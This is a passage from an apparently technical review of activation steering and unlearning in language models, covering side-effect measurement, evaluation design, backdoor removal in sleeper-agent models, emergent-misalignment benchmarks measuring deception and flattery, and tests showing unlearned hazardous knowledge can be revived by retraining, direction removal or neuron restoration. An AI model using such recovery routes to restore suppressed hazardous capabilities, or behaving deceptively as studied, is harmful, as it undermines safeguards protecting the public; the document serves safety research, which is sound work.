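
Unlearning damages related knowledge for the same reason. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls two entities, such as two people, superposed if their representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer.

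### Predicting side effects from overlap

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested whether measuring overlaps can predict the damage. They steered three models along about 50 directions each, and a judge model scored the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

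Cosine similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. It is symmetric, so it can't capture how the side effects differ depending on which of two directions is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Low similarity to the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

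These experiments added vectors instead of deleting them, so the figures may differ for projection. The difficulty is the same, though, because the overlap formula gives the exact loss only for a layer that reads the edited activation directly, and later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. Raj (2026) also found in *How Far Can You Steer?* that the similarity of two behaviours' directions predicted side effects only modestly.

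Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how a change would spread to later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. In 68 to 78% of the cases they flagged, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The size of an effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, so some behaviours seem easy to disturb whatever the developer is trying to change.

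### Are neurons less mixed than directions?

An MLP contains thousands of *neurons*, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active. Many researchers had stopped studying single neurons because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which superposition would explain. Several publications in 2026 challenge this view.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3 32B have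 one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These preliminary estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with measurements on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added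 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

The sparsity result looks weaker across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. A developer who wants to inspect or edit neurons has to deal with the number, not the share. This counts against the claim that few neurons matter, but it doesn't show that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts.

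Both views could be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs it more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A neuron could then serve a single function and still write along a direction that overlaps with many others.

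If features overlap in the residual stream, deleting a direction can weaken features unrelated to the unwanted factor, and the developer can find out which ones only by testing. If neurons mostly have one function, the developer could instead switch off the neurons that write the unwanted direction. As with autoencoder latents, this would change nothing on text that doesn't activate those neurons.

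A neuron that performs a single function can still be used in unrelated contexts. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to suppress knowledge of hacking tools could therefore also affect an answer about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pre-training, so an unwanted behaviour is likely to depend on neurons that wanted behaviours need too. Studying individual neurons should therefore make the damage easier to foresee, but removal would still cause some.

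### Content shared by many directions

Much of the damage can come from something many estimated directions share. In Ong and colleagues' data, a single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. It ranged from the model taking more initiative and explaining more to the model becoming terse. The dominant pattern in unsteered answers explained only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variation, so steering must have introduced most of this structure. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

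The shared pattern may already be in the directions, or later layers may respond similarly to different directions. A developer can test the first possibility by estimating a direction for elaborate answers, subtracting it from the unwanted direction, and repeating the edit. This would probably not remove every side effect. When Ong and colleagues removed the shared pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged. Sometimes the behaviour itself contaminates the direction. With Kim and colleagues' refusal backdoors, for example, the contrast largely measured refusal.

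### Early layers and unusual activations

A change in an early layer passes through every later layer, and each can amplify it. If each layer increased the change by 5%, it would be 4.3 times as large after 30 layers but only 1.3 times as large after five. This may be why NEEDLE did much more damage when it started at the first layer than at layer 12, although both edits covered almost the same number of layers.

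An edit can also produce activations that later layers can't process properly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely gives activations that no prompt can produce. The proof assumes realistic starting weights, and the paper extends the result to trained models. The result alone doesn't imply damage, because even a harmless change would almost always have this effect. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so the activations they produce are isolated points, and almost any change to an activation gives one that isn't among them.

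How far activations move from their usual range probably matters more. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes, rather than shows, that capability falls steadily as steering moves activations away from that range. Experiments provide some support. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving activations along the curve on which natural activations lie produced outputs that resembled normal ones, while moving them in a straight line produced outputs far from normal. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar difference when steering a model's estimate of a distribution's mean.

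Projection can also move activations out of their usual range. If values along a direction normally lie between 8 and 12, projection sets them all to 0, which later layers have never received. Setting them all to the average, 10, removes just as much information but keeps them within the range. LEACE does this because it removes only deviations from the mean. For an unwanted factor, the average should come from text without the behaviour, or the edit will leave part of the factor in every activation.

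Changing the strength of a steering vector can change which behaviour it produces. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that worked separately but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. These vectors were optimised to have these effects, so ordinary difference-in-means directions may be more predictable. Ong and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between strength and effect over a range where the text remained coherent, but a developer still can't rule out unexpected effects at untested strengths.

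### How an average hides a loss

Most studies measure damage with broad benchmarks such as MMLU and report one average, which can hide a large loss on a single task. Suppose a model scores 70% on each of 40 tasks, and an edit lowers one task to 30% and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls only to 69%, so a developer who accepts losses of up to one point would approve the edit, although the model has lost more than half of its accuracy on that task. If the other 39 tasks each improved by half a point, the average would fall by only about 0.5 points.

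Raj avoids some of this by judging an edit by its worst result on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). For each benchmark $k$, let $L_k$ be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. An edit passes if

$$\min_k L_k \geq -\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss the developer will accept. A gain on one benchmark can't offset a loss on another, but each benchmark is still an average over many subjects. Edits that passed could still damage capabilities outside the three benchmarks. Raj looked for such losses with GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and with predictions of Wikipedia text.

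Researchers test neighbouring capabilities because damage is most likely there, but these tests miss damage to any capability they don't cover. The prompts must also be able to elicit the affected behaviour, so Ong and colleagues used six kinds, including coding tasks, angry complaints from users and requests that sound harmful. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine.

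### Ghost Hunt: damage that multiple-choice tests missed

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering the models' activations. The method was meant for a user who downloads a modified model from a stranger and can't tell whether it has a backdoor. That user wouldn't know the trigger, so the researchers needed a direction they could compute without it.

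*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* replicates a type of probe that detects "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden backdoors, using six questions that Anthropic had published for such a probe. The probe's direction is a difference in mean activations, computed from prompts that contrast aligned with misaligned behaviour without mentioning any trigger. A new prompt's detection score is the projection of its activations onto this direction.

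Steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering along random directions. Without that comparison, the probe direction might have looked useful. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a model family without breaking the model. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but the user in this scenario wouldn't have it.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. One likely reason is the way many of these tests compute their scores. Raj's behaviour tests, for example, compare only the two permitted answers:

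$$\pi = \frac{e^{z^{+}}}{e^{z^{+}} + e^{z^{-}}}$$

Here $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. If an edited model gives the right letter a probability of 0.6%, the wrong letter 0.2%, and nonsense the remaining 99.2%, it scores $0.6 / 0.8 = 75\%$, although it would almost never write either letter.

Errors also accumulate in longer answers. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error, a one-token answer has no errors 99% of the time, and a 200-token answer only 13%. The experiment tested only steering, on fairly small models, but these problems with multiple-choice tests would also apply to projection and unlearning.

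### KL divergence, safety and judged quality

KL divergence on ordinary prompts covers the model's whole next-token distribution, so it can detect changes that leave benchmark answers the same. But it doesn't distinguish damage from improvement, and like a benchmark score, it is usually an average. An average divergence of 0.05 can mean a small shift on every prompt, or a divergence of 5 on 1% of prompts and none on the others. If no prompt involves the damaged capability, the measurement won't detect the damage.

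Safety behaviour needs separate tests. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering against certain hallucinations caused large swings in implicit bias and political views in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, especially without a filter that rejected directions with a high KL divergence. Reducing one kind of bias could also increase another. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and measure, so a good result for one model is weak evidence of a good result for another.

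Free text shows damage that the other measures miss, but somebody has to judge the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers prompted to show the same traits. Their relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting. These averages cover all trials, so steering at well-chosen strengths may do better. Coherence scores can also miss factual errors.

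### EMERGE: separating misalignment from capability loss

A model that has become less competent can look misaligned, because wrong answers can resemble bad advice. EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues and colleagues published in November 2026, measures competence and misalignment separately. It uses 3,202 prompts to test for eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with mass-casualty weapons, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and flattery. It excludes prompts from the domain of the fine-tuning data.

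For nearly every harmful dataset, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning process caused the misalignment in the models trained on harmful data.

A refusal counts as a good answer to a dangerous request, but EMERGE excludes refusals when testing for hallucination because they contain nothing to check. Otherwise, a model that refused every question would appear never to hallucinate.

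If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, EMERGE reports

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This is the increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase. A rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5. Large values therefore need careful interpretation when the starting rate was high, as it was for deception (46 to 70%).

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. The table shows averages for five of the models, with changes in percentage points in the last two columns:

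| Model | Average misalignment shift | Capability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

EMERGE measures capability as the average score on science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tests. It flags a model if capability falls by more than five points while misalignment rises, so some of Ministral's high misalignment score may reflect lost competence. Capability benchmarks alone can miss damage. Qwen3 8B's capability score rose slightly, but the model gave coherent answers far less often. EMERGE calculates misalignment only from coherent answers, so a large fall in coherence also leaves the misalignment score based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

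Models with the same misalignment rate can also be misaligned in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A developer who removed a direction until the rate on those questions reached zero could leave such a shift in place.

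EMERGE measures the effects of fine-tuning, but a developer can run the same tests before and after removing a direction. Its results are limited because judge models assign the behaviour scores, and because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

### When a low attack success rate conceals poor answers

Backdoor studies often measure success by checking whether the model still produces the attacker's output. Suppose a trigger makes a model reply, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." If the test looks for that exact text, an edit that changes the reply to "We are sorry. We cannot help with that" or to gibberish will be scored as having removed the backdoor.

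A better measure is the share of good answers that the removal restores. Let $g$ be the share of good answers to prompts with the trigger after the edit, and $g_0$ the share of good answers to the same prompts without the trigger before it. The behaviour that remains is

$$1 - \frac{g}{g_0}$$

If $g_0 = 80\%$ and $g = 40\%$, half of the attack's effect on answer quality remains, even if the attacker's sentence never appears. This measure can also change which edit looks best, since the layer or strength that most reliably suppresses one sentence may damage the answers most. The developer should separately check prompts without the trigger, because an edit can restore answers to triggered prompts and make ordinary answers worse.

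### Designing the evaluation

A developer should choose which neighbouring capabilities to test before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to report only the tests that went well. The list should include the task that the fine-tuning was for, concepts related to the unwanted factor, safety behaviours, and behaviours that other edits have disturbed, since some seem to be fragile in general. With many tests, some will show a loss by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 67 tests of a harmless edit would give about three false alarms, so Ong and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

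The edited model needs to be compared with several baselines. Comparing it with the model just before the edit shows the damage the removal caused. A comparison with the original model shows whether earlier damage from fine-tuning remains. A copy fine-tuned on clean data, such as the control in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, shows what model the developer would have had without the unwanted factor.

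Matched random controls answer several different questions. Raj used three kinds:

- A random vector of the same length shows what any push of that size does.
- A direction computed from the same examples with shuffled labels shows whether the estimate depends on the behaviour or only on the examples.
- A direction that causes the same KL divergence on unrelated text shows whether the change in behaviour is larger than an equally disruptive edit would produce.

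The behaviour directions clearly outperformed all three. For projection, activations should also vary about as much along the random direction as along the deleted one, as they did in Jiang's tests.

The developer should also test a range of strengths. For steering, Raj measures strength as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. A vector of length 5 therefore has a strength of 10% at a layer where activations typically have length 50, and 2.5% where they have length 200. For projection, the developer can vary the fraction of the component removed, the number of directions and the number of layers.

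A sweep makes it possible to compare methods at equal removal. Suppose that two methods give these losses on a neighbouring capability:

| Unwanted behaviour removed | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 80% | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 4 points | 9 points |

At 80% removal, method B does more damage to other capabilities than method A, so a developer who needs to remove most of the behaviour should choose A. But if the default settings remove 95% with A and 50% with B, a study that tests only these settings will report losses of 4 points for A and 0.2 for B, which will make B look much gentler.

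Choosing the best strength and measuring its damage on the same questions also makes the result look too good. Raj therefore chose each strength on one set of questions and tested it unchanged on new ones. The effects on the target behaviours carried over well (rank correlation 0.945), but the damage often exceeded the limits. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within a one-point loss on all three benchmarks. This rose to 72.7% with a three-point limit and 76.8% with a five-point limit.

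Some of the failures at the one-point limit are probably noise. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 8% of 1,500 questions, equally often for better and for worse. Its true effect on accuracy is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval will typically be more than one point below zero, so the edit will usually fail Raj's test. Ruling out a one-point loss therefore takes several thousand questions for each capability, and few benchmarks have that many for the narrow, closely related capabilities where damage is most likely.

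## Tests of whether the factor is gone or only hidden

A low score on the unwanted behaviour is weak evidence of removal. To answer a question, a model has to recognise the subject, retrieve the fact, carry it through the later layers and put it into words. An edit that breaks any of these steps can reduce the score to chance while the fact stays in the weights. A model too damaged to write coherent text will also score at chance.

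A score far below chance suggests that the model still has the knowledge. Guessing on questions with four answer choices would give 25%, so a model that is right only 5% of the time must be able to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Checking activations or weights instead of answers doesn't settle whether the factor is gone. Small neural networks could still predict gender from activations after LEACE, and Nadaf found the persona subspace again in a model whose weights had been edited to clear it. Researchers therefore try to bring the factor back by retraining the model, intervening on its activations or changing the questions. If the factor returns, it may have survived in some form, though retraining can also teach it again. A failed attempt doesn't show that the factor is gone, because a better one might have worked.

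### Relearning

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a test that retrains a model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then asks it about the others. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 200 people. Retraining it on 100 of them gives it no information about the other 100, so if it then gets those right, the information must still have been in its weights. The test works only if the second group of facts can't be guessed from the first. For example, a model retrained on Ana's date of birth could work out her star sign without having stored it.

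Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about later work. Such a percentage includes lucky guesses. If a model originally answered 60% of four-choice questions correctly, 88% of that is 52.8%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 27.8 of the original 35 points, so the model has recovered 79% of its accuracy above chance.

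To check that the retraining test detects stored facts, the researchers taught a model pairs of names and birthdays by training one set of layers, then ran gradient ascent on only the other layers. This left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged, and retraining recovered the facts.

In a summary published by the research programme MATS, Deeb and Roger also warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may overestimate how well unlearning works on facts from pre-training. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to remove something that fine-tuning introduced, but less relevant to emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning seems to strengthen a direction the model already had.

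Newer results mostly agree with the 2024 finding. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies to support the claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki and colleagues, found that training on ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject recovered most of the capabilities RMU had supposedly removed. This weakness may not be inevitable, since Sondej and Yang's CIR kept far more of its effect than older methods did after an attempt to restore the knowledge.

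Developers of new methods now often run such tests, though sometimes on a small scale. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method with reworded questions over five runs, but with relearning in only one. Relearning is probably the more important test, because *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found it substantially more aggressive than changes to the prompt in experiments on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors.

### Stored, or only easy to learn again?

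Successful relearning proves that the model had stored the information when the facts are independent of one another. It doesn't prove this for a character trait, because each example of the trait is evidence about all the others. A few dozen insulting answers can teach a model to insult people in general, even if nothing of the original trait was left.

The developer needs a control model that never had the trait. If the control needs $n_0$ training examples to reach a certain rate of bad answers and the edited model needs $n$, the saving is

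$$1 - \frac{n}{n_0}$$

Suppose the control model needs 400 examples to learn the trait. If the edited model needs 40, which is 90% fewer, that suggests much of the trait survived. If it needs 380, which is only 5% fewer, the two models are practically the same on this test. Without the control, a developer who saw the trait return after 380 examples might wrongly conclude that the removal had failed.

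The right retraining data depend on the factor:

- A backdoor resembles a birthday, because nothing in ordinary text tells a model which phrase should produce which response. If training on text without the trigger revives the backdoor, the model must have stored the link.
- The biography classifier would learn its gender shortcut again from any data in which most nurses are women, and so would a model that had never used the shortcut. Only a return after training on balanced data shows that the shortcut survived.
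- Emergent misalignment is the hardest case. The original model may already contain the persona subspace, so a control that has never seen harmful data may also become misaligned quickly. A removal that brings the edited model back to the control's level has undone the fine-tuning, even if both models remain easy to corrupt.

Failed relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model that resists fine-tuning in general would pass the test with all its knowledge intact. The developer can check for this by trying to teach the model something new and harmless. If it can't learn that either, the relearning test shows very little.

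### Asking in other ways

A model that fails to answer the benchmark's questions may still answer others on the same subject. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). They taught it the TOFU biographies of authors, used four methods to make it forget two of those authors, and asked 40 questions about the two in eight styles. Some prompts gave the model a role or claimed authority, while others only reworded the question. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and the researchers counted scores above 0.2 as leaks.

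| Method | Forget quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model trained without them, with 1 as the best score. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored close to 1 but still leaked almost as often as a model that had forgotten nothing. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes this as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery.

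The gap may be due as much to how forget quality is measured as to clever prompts. Even the most direct prompts, which asked for a full factual answer with little disguise, produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5% of cases. In TOFU, forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, and with only 40 questions the test can easily miss a real difference. Multiple-choice prompts leaked least (45 to 70%), so a benchmark that relies on them may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

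The leak rates are probably too high. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge model on seven. In one of the other three, the model made up an answer, saying that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. The judge gave this response 0.739, although the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

Some correct answers may also be guesses. In the researchers' main example, the model unlearned with SimNPO correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could infer from the surname. Gupta and colleagues did not report the leak rate of a model that had never seen the biographies, so it is unclear how much of the 72.8 to 84.3% comes from guessing. Other responses are much harder to explain as guesses. For example, after NPO, the model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's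 parents had influenced his style.

The questions that caused the most leakage also differed between methods. Across 320 matched prompts, the correlations between the methods' leak scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. A set of questions that exposes hidden knowledge after one method may therefore miss it after another.

Translating the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of responses, but the researchers measured these leaks by word overlap instead of using the judge. Leaks reached 10% in German and were zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which may partly reflect how the measure handles non-Latin scripts. The researchers also did not test the model before unlearning, and it might not have answered well in these languages either.

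### RMU and the noise in the activations

Researchers can also look inside the model for the mechanism that lowers the score. RMU is an obvious candidate for this kind of test because it only pushes activations on the forget set towards a random vector.

An informal research note from 2024 compared an RMU version of Zephyr 7B with the original. On prompts about hazardous subjects, the length of the RMU model's activations jumped sharply at the layer that the training had targeted, and its answers consisted of blank lines and fragments. Projecting out the added noise made the answers coherent again and restored about 71% of the accuracy lost on hazardous biology and 45% of that lost on cybersecurity.

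The rest was not recovered in this test, possibly because RMU changes what existing neurons write. For example, a neuron that used to add a useful vector $b$ to the residual stream might now add noise $c\,u$ instead. Projecting out $u$ would remove the noise but not restore $b$. The note proposes an explanation of this kind, but its preliminary tests were inconclusive.

A follow-up in 2026 ran similar tests on versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had unlearned with six methods. It used three interventions. One checked whether the models were merely refusing to answer, but it gave a clean test for only one model and recovered no knowledge there. Another removed the average shift that unlearning had caused in the activations, and the last trained the model on an unrelated subject. The original model answered 73.2% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. Results for four of the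 methods were:

| Method | After unlearning | Shift removed | Unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| NPO | 27% | 56.4% | 49.3% |
| IDK-AP | 35% | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 26% | No confirmed rise | 54.1% |

IDK-AP trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. Removing random directions had no significant effect, so the rises in the third column aren't caused merely by disturbing the model.

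Not all of these rises show that hidden knowledge came back. The gradient ascent model's score on general knowledge rose from 24.9% to 54.7% after the unrelated training, so the training probably repaired a broken model. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, which makes its recovered multiple-choice score hard to interpret.

RMU gives the clearest evidence that knowledge was hidden rather than removed. After unrelated training, accuracy on hazardous biology rose by more than 41 points, while accuracy on general knowledge fell by 3.3. But when the investigator read the explanations behind answers that had become correct after the shift was removed, only 40% of them supported the answer, compared with 63% for answers that had been correct throughout. Multiple-choice scores can therefore exaggerate recovery as well as forgetting.

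### Answers that still rank first

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap applied their work on single neurons to publicly available models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge.

Part of the evidence comes from scoring the same test in a different way. According to 凤凰网, the test has 1,987 questions, and some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter, which is the usual method. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

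This result alone doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. A model with no knowledge of the subject can sometimes pick the right answer because it sounds the most plausible, and the questions a model used to get right probably include many that can be answered this way. Scores from a model never trained on cybersecurity would show how much this affects the result.

The interventions are stronger evidence that the knowledge is only hidden. In models trained with K-FADE and CUT, two other unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. So few neurons are unlikely to have held all that knowledge, since in 15 of 18 cases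 in the companion study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact.

In one of the two main ways the models hid their knowledge, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that scrambled the later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test hid knowledge this way. Shone and Dunlap describe the mechanism as "backdoor"-like, so a developer who uses it to unlearn one unwanted factor may be adding another.

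In the other group, which included gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be outweighed near the output. Training had increased the activity of neurons that respond to all text, by 3 to 50 times for most of these methods and by up to several hundred times for TAR. Since these neurons are also active on harmless text, the increase might explain some of the collateral damage from unlearning.

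### Further ordinary training

The relearning tests so far were designed to bring back what had been removed. Glass and colleagues instead tested whether an edit to the weights survives the fine-tuning that users ordinarily do. They took five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used weight orthogonalisation to suppress one of their existing behaviours, completely in the Llama models and partly in the other two. They then trained each edited model in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers and by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the model's own answers.

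Their first measure compares the rate of the behaviour before the edit ($R_0$), after it ($R_{\text{edit}}$) and after the further training ($R_{\text{ft}}$):

$$P = \frac{R_0 - R_{\text{ft}}}{R_0 - R_{\text{edit}}}$$

The *preservation* of an edit is the fraction of its reduction in a behaviour that remains after later training. It is 1 if the behaviour stays as rare as the edit made it, and 0 if it returns to its original rate. If an edit lowers a rate from 90% to 10% and later training raises it to 50%, preservation is 0.5.

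| Model | Before edit | After edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. The two methods used different data and settings, so these figures are not a fair comparison between them. About 0.1% of the supervised examples showed the suppressed behaviour outright. The RLHF runs had no such examples, and the model only received lower scores on some prompts when it failed to show the behaviour.

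The second measure, the *vector recovery ratio*, shows how much of the edit the training reversed. If $W_0$, $W_{\text{edit}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$ are the same matrix at the three stages and $d$ is the deleted direction, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d \cdot W_{\text{ft}} \rVert - \lVert d \cdot W_{\text{edit}} \rVert}{\lVert d \cdot W_0 \rVert - \lVert d \cdot W_{\text{edit}} \rVert}$$

The ratio is 0 if the matrix writes along $d$ as strongly as it did after the edit, and 1 if it writes as strongly as it did originally. Across all runs, the ratio averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.02. It did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour returned.

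Even these small figures overstate the reversal, because $\rho$ also rises when the matrix writes along $d$ in response to different inputs than before. Suppose $d \cdot W$ was $(10, 0)$ before the edit, $(0, 0)$ after it and $(0.01, 0.1)$ after the training. Its length is now about 0.1, so $\rho$ is 1%, but only 0.01 of the original 10 has come back, which is 0.1%. Glass and colleagues found that reversal in this stricter sense averaged 0.09%.

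The behaviour must therefore have returned largely by other routes, though Glass and colleagues did not identify them. A developer who checks that the edit is still in the weights learns almost nothing about whether it still works. The researchers also expect that deleting $d$ again won't help if the behaviour no longer depends on it, but they did not test this.

The experiment also can't show whether the behaviour was stored elsewhere or learned again. Unedited models showed it about as often after the supervised training (94%) as before (90%), so the training doesn't make just any model behave this way more often. The better control would be a model that had never had the behaviour, trained on the same data.

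Glass and colleagues argue that the more later training works against an edit, the more the edit weakens. Their other edit, which made answers shorter, fits this claim on average. The data contained little that directly contradicted brevity, and preservation was 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.03 after RLHF. But in SOLAR, supervised fine-tuning undid this edit completely, so the obvious content of the training data doesn't reliably predict whether an edit will survive.

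### When hiding is good enough

Hiding the factor can be enough if it is an accidental trait, nobody is trying to bring it back, and the developer controls how the model runs. For example, a company that finds its support assistant too flattering can project out a direction associated with flattery on its own servers. Users can't access the weights and have no reason to search for prompts that restore the flattery. The company still has to test prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, because those can restore it by accident.

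Removing a planted backdoor has to meet a higher standard even when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the attacker knows the trigger and can try variations of it. So does removing hazardous knowledge, since some users will keep rewording their questions.

Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, so the important measure is how much less work it takes to revive the factor than to create it. For a trait like flattery the difference is small, because anyone can train a flattering model. For hazardous knowledge it can be large, because unrelated training may be enough to bring hidden knowledge back, while teaching it to a model that lacks it requires finding and checking the material first.

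Users can revive a factor by accident. In experiments by Glass and colleagues, only about one training example in a thousand showed the suppressed behaviour. They also cite evidence that quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, can restore unlearned knowledge. The developer should therefore repeat the behavioural tests after every change to the model and, for open models, publish the tests so that users can run them. If the developer runs the model, editing at inference time has the advantage that the developer can recompute the direction after each round of training.

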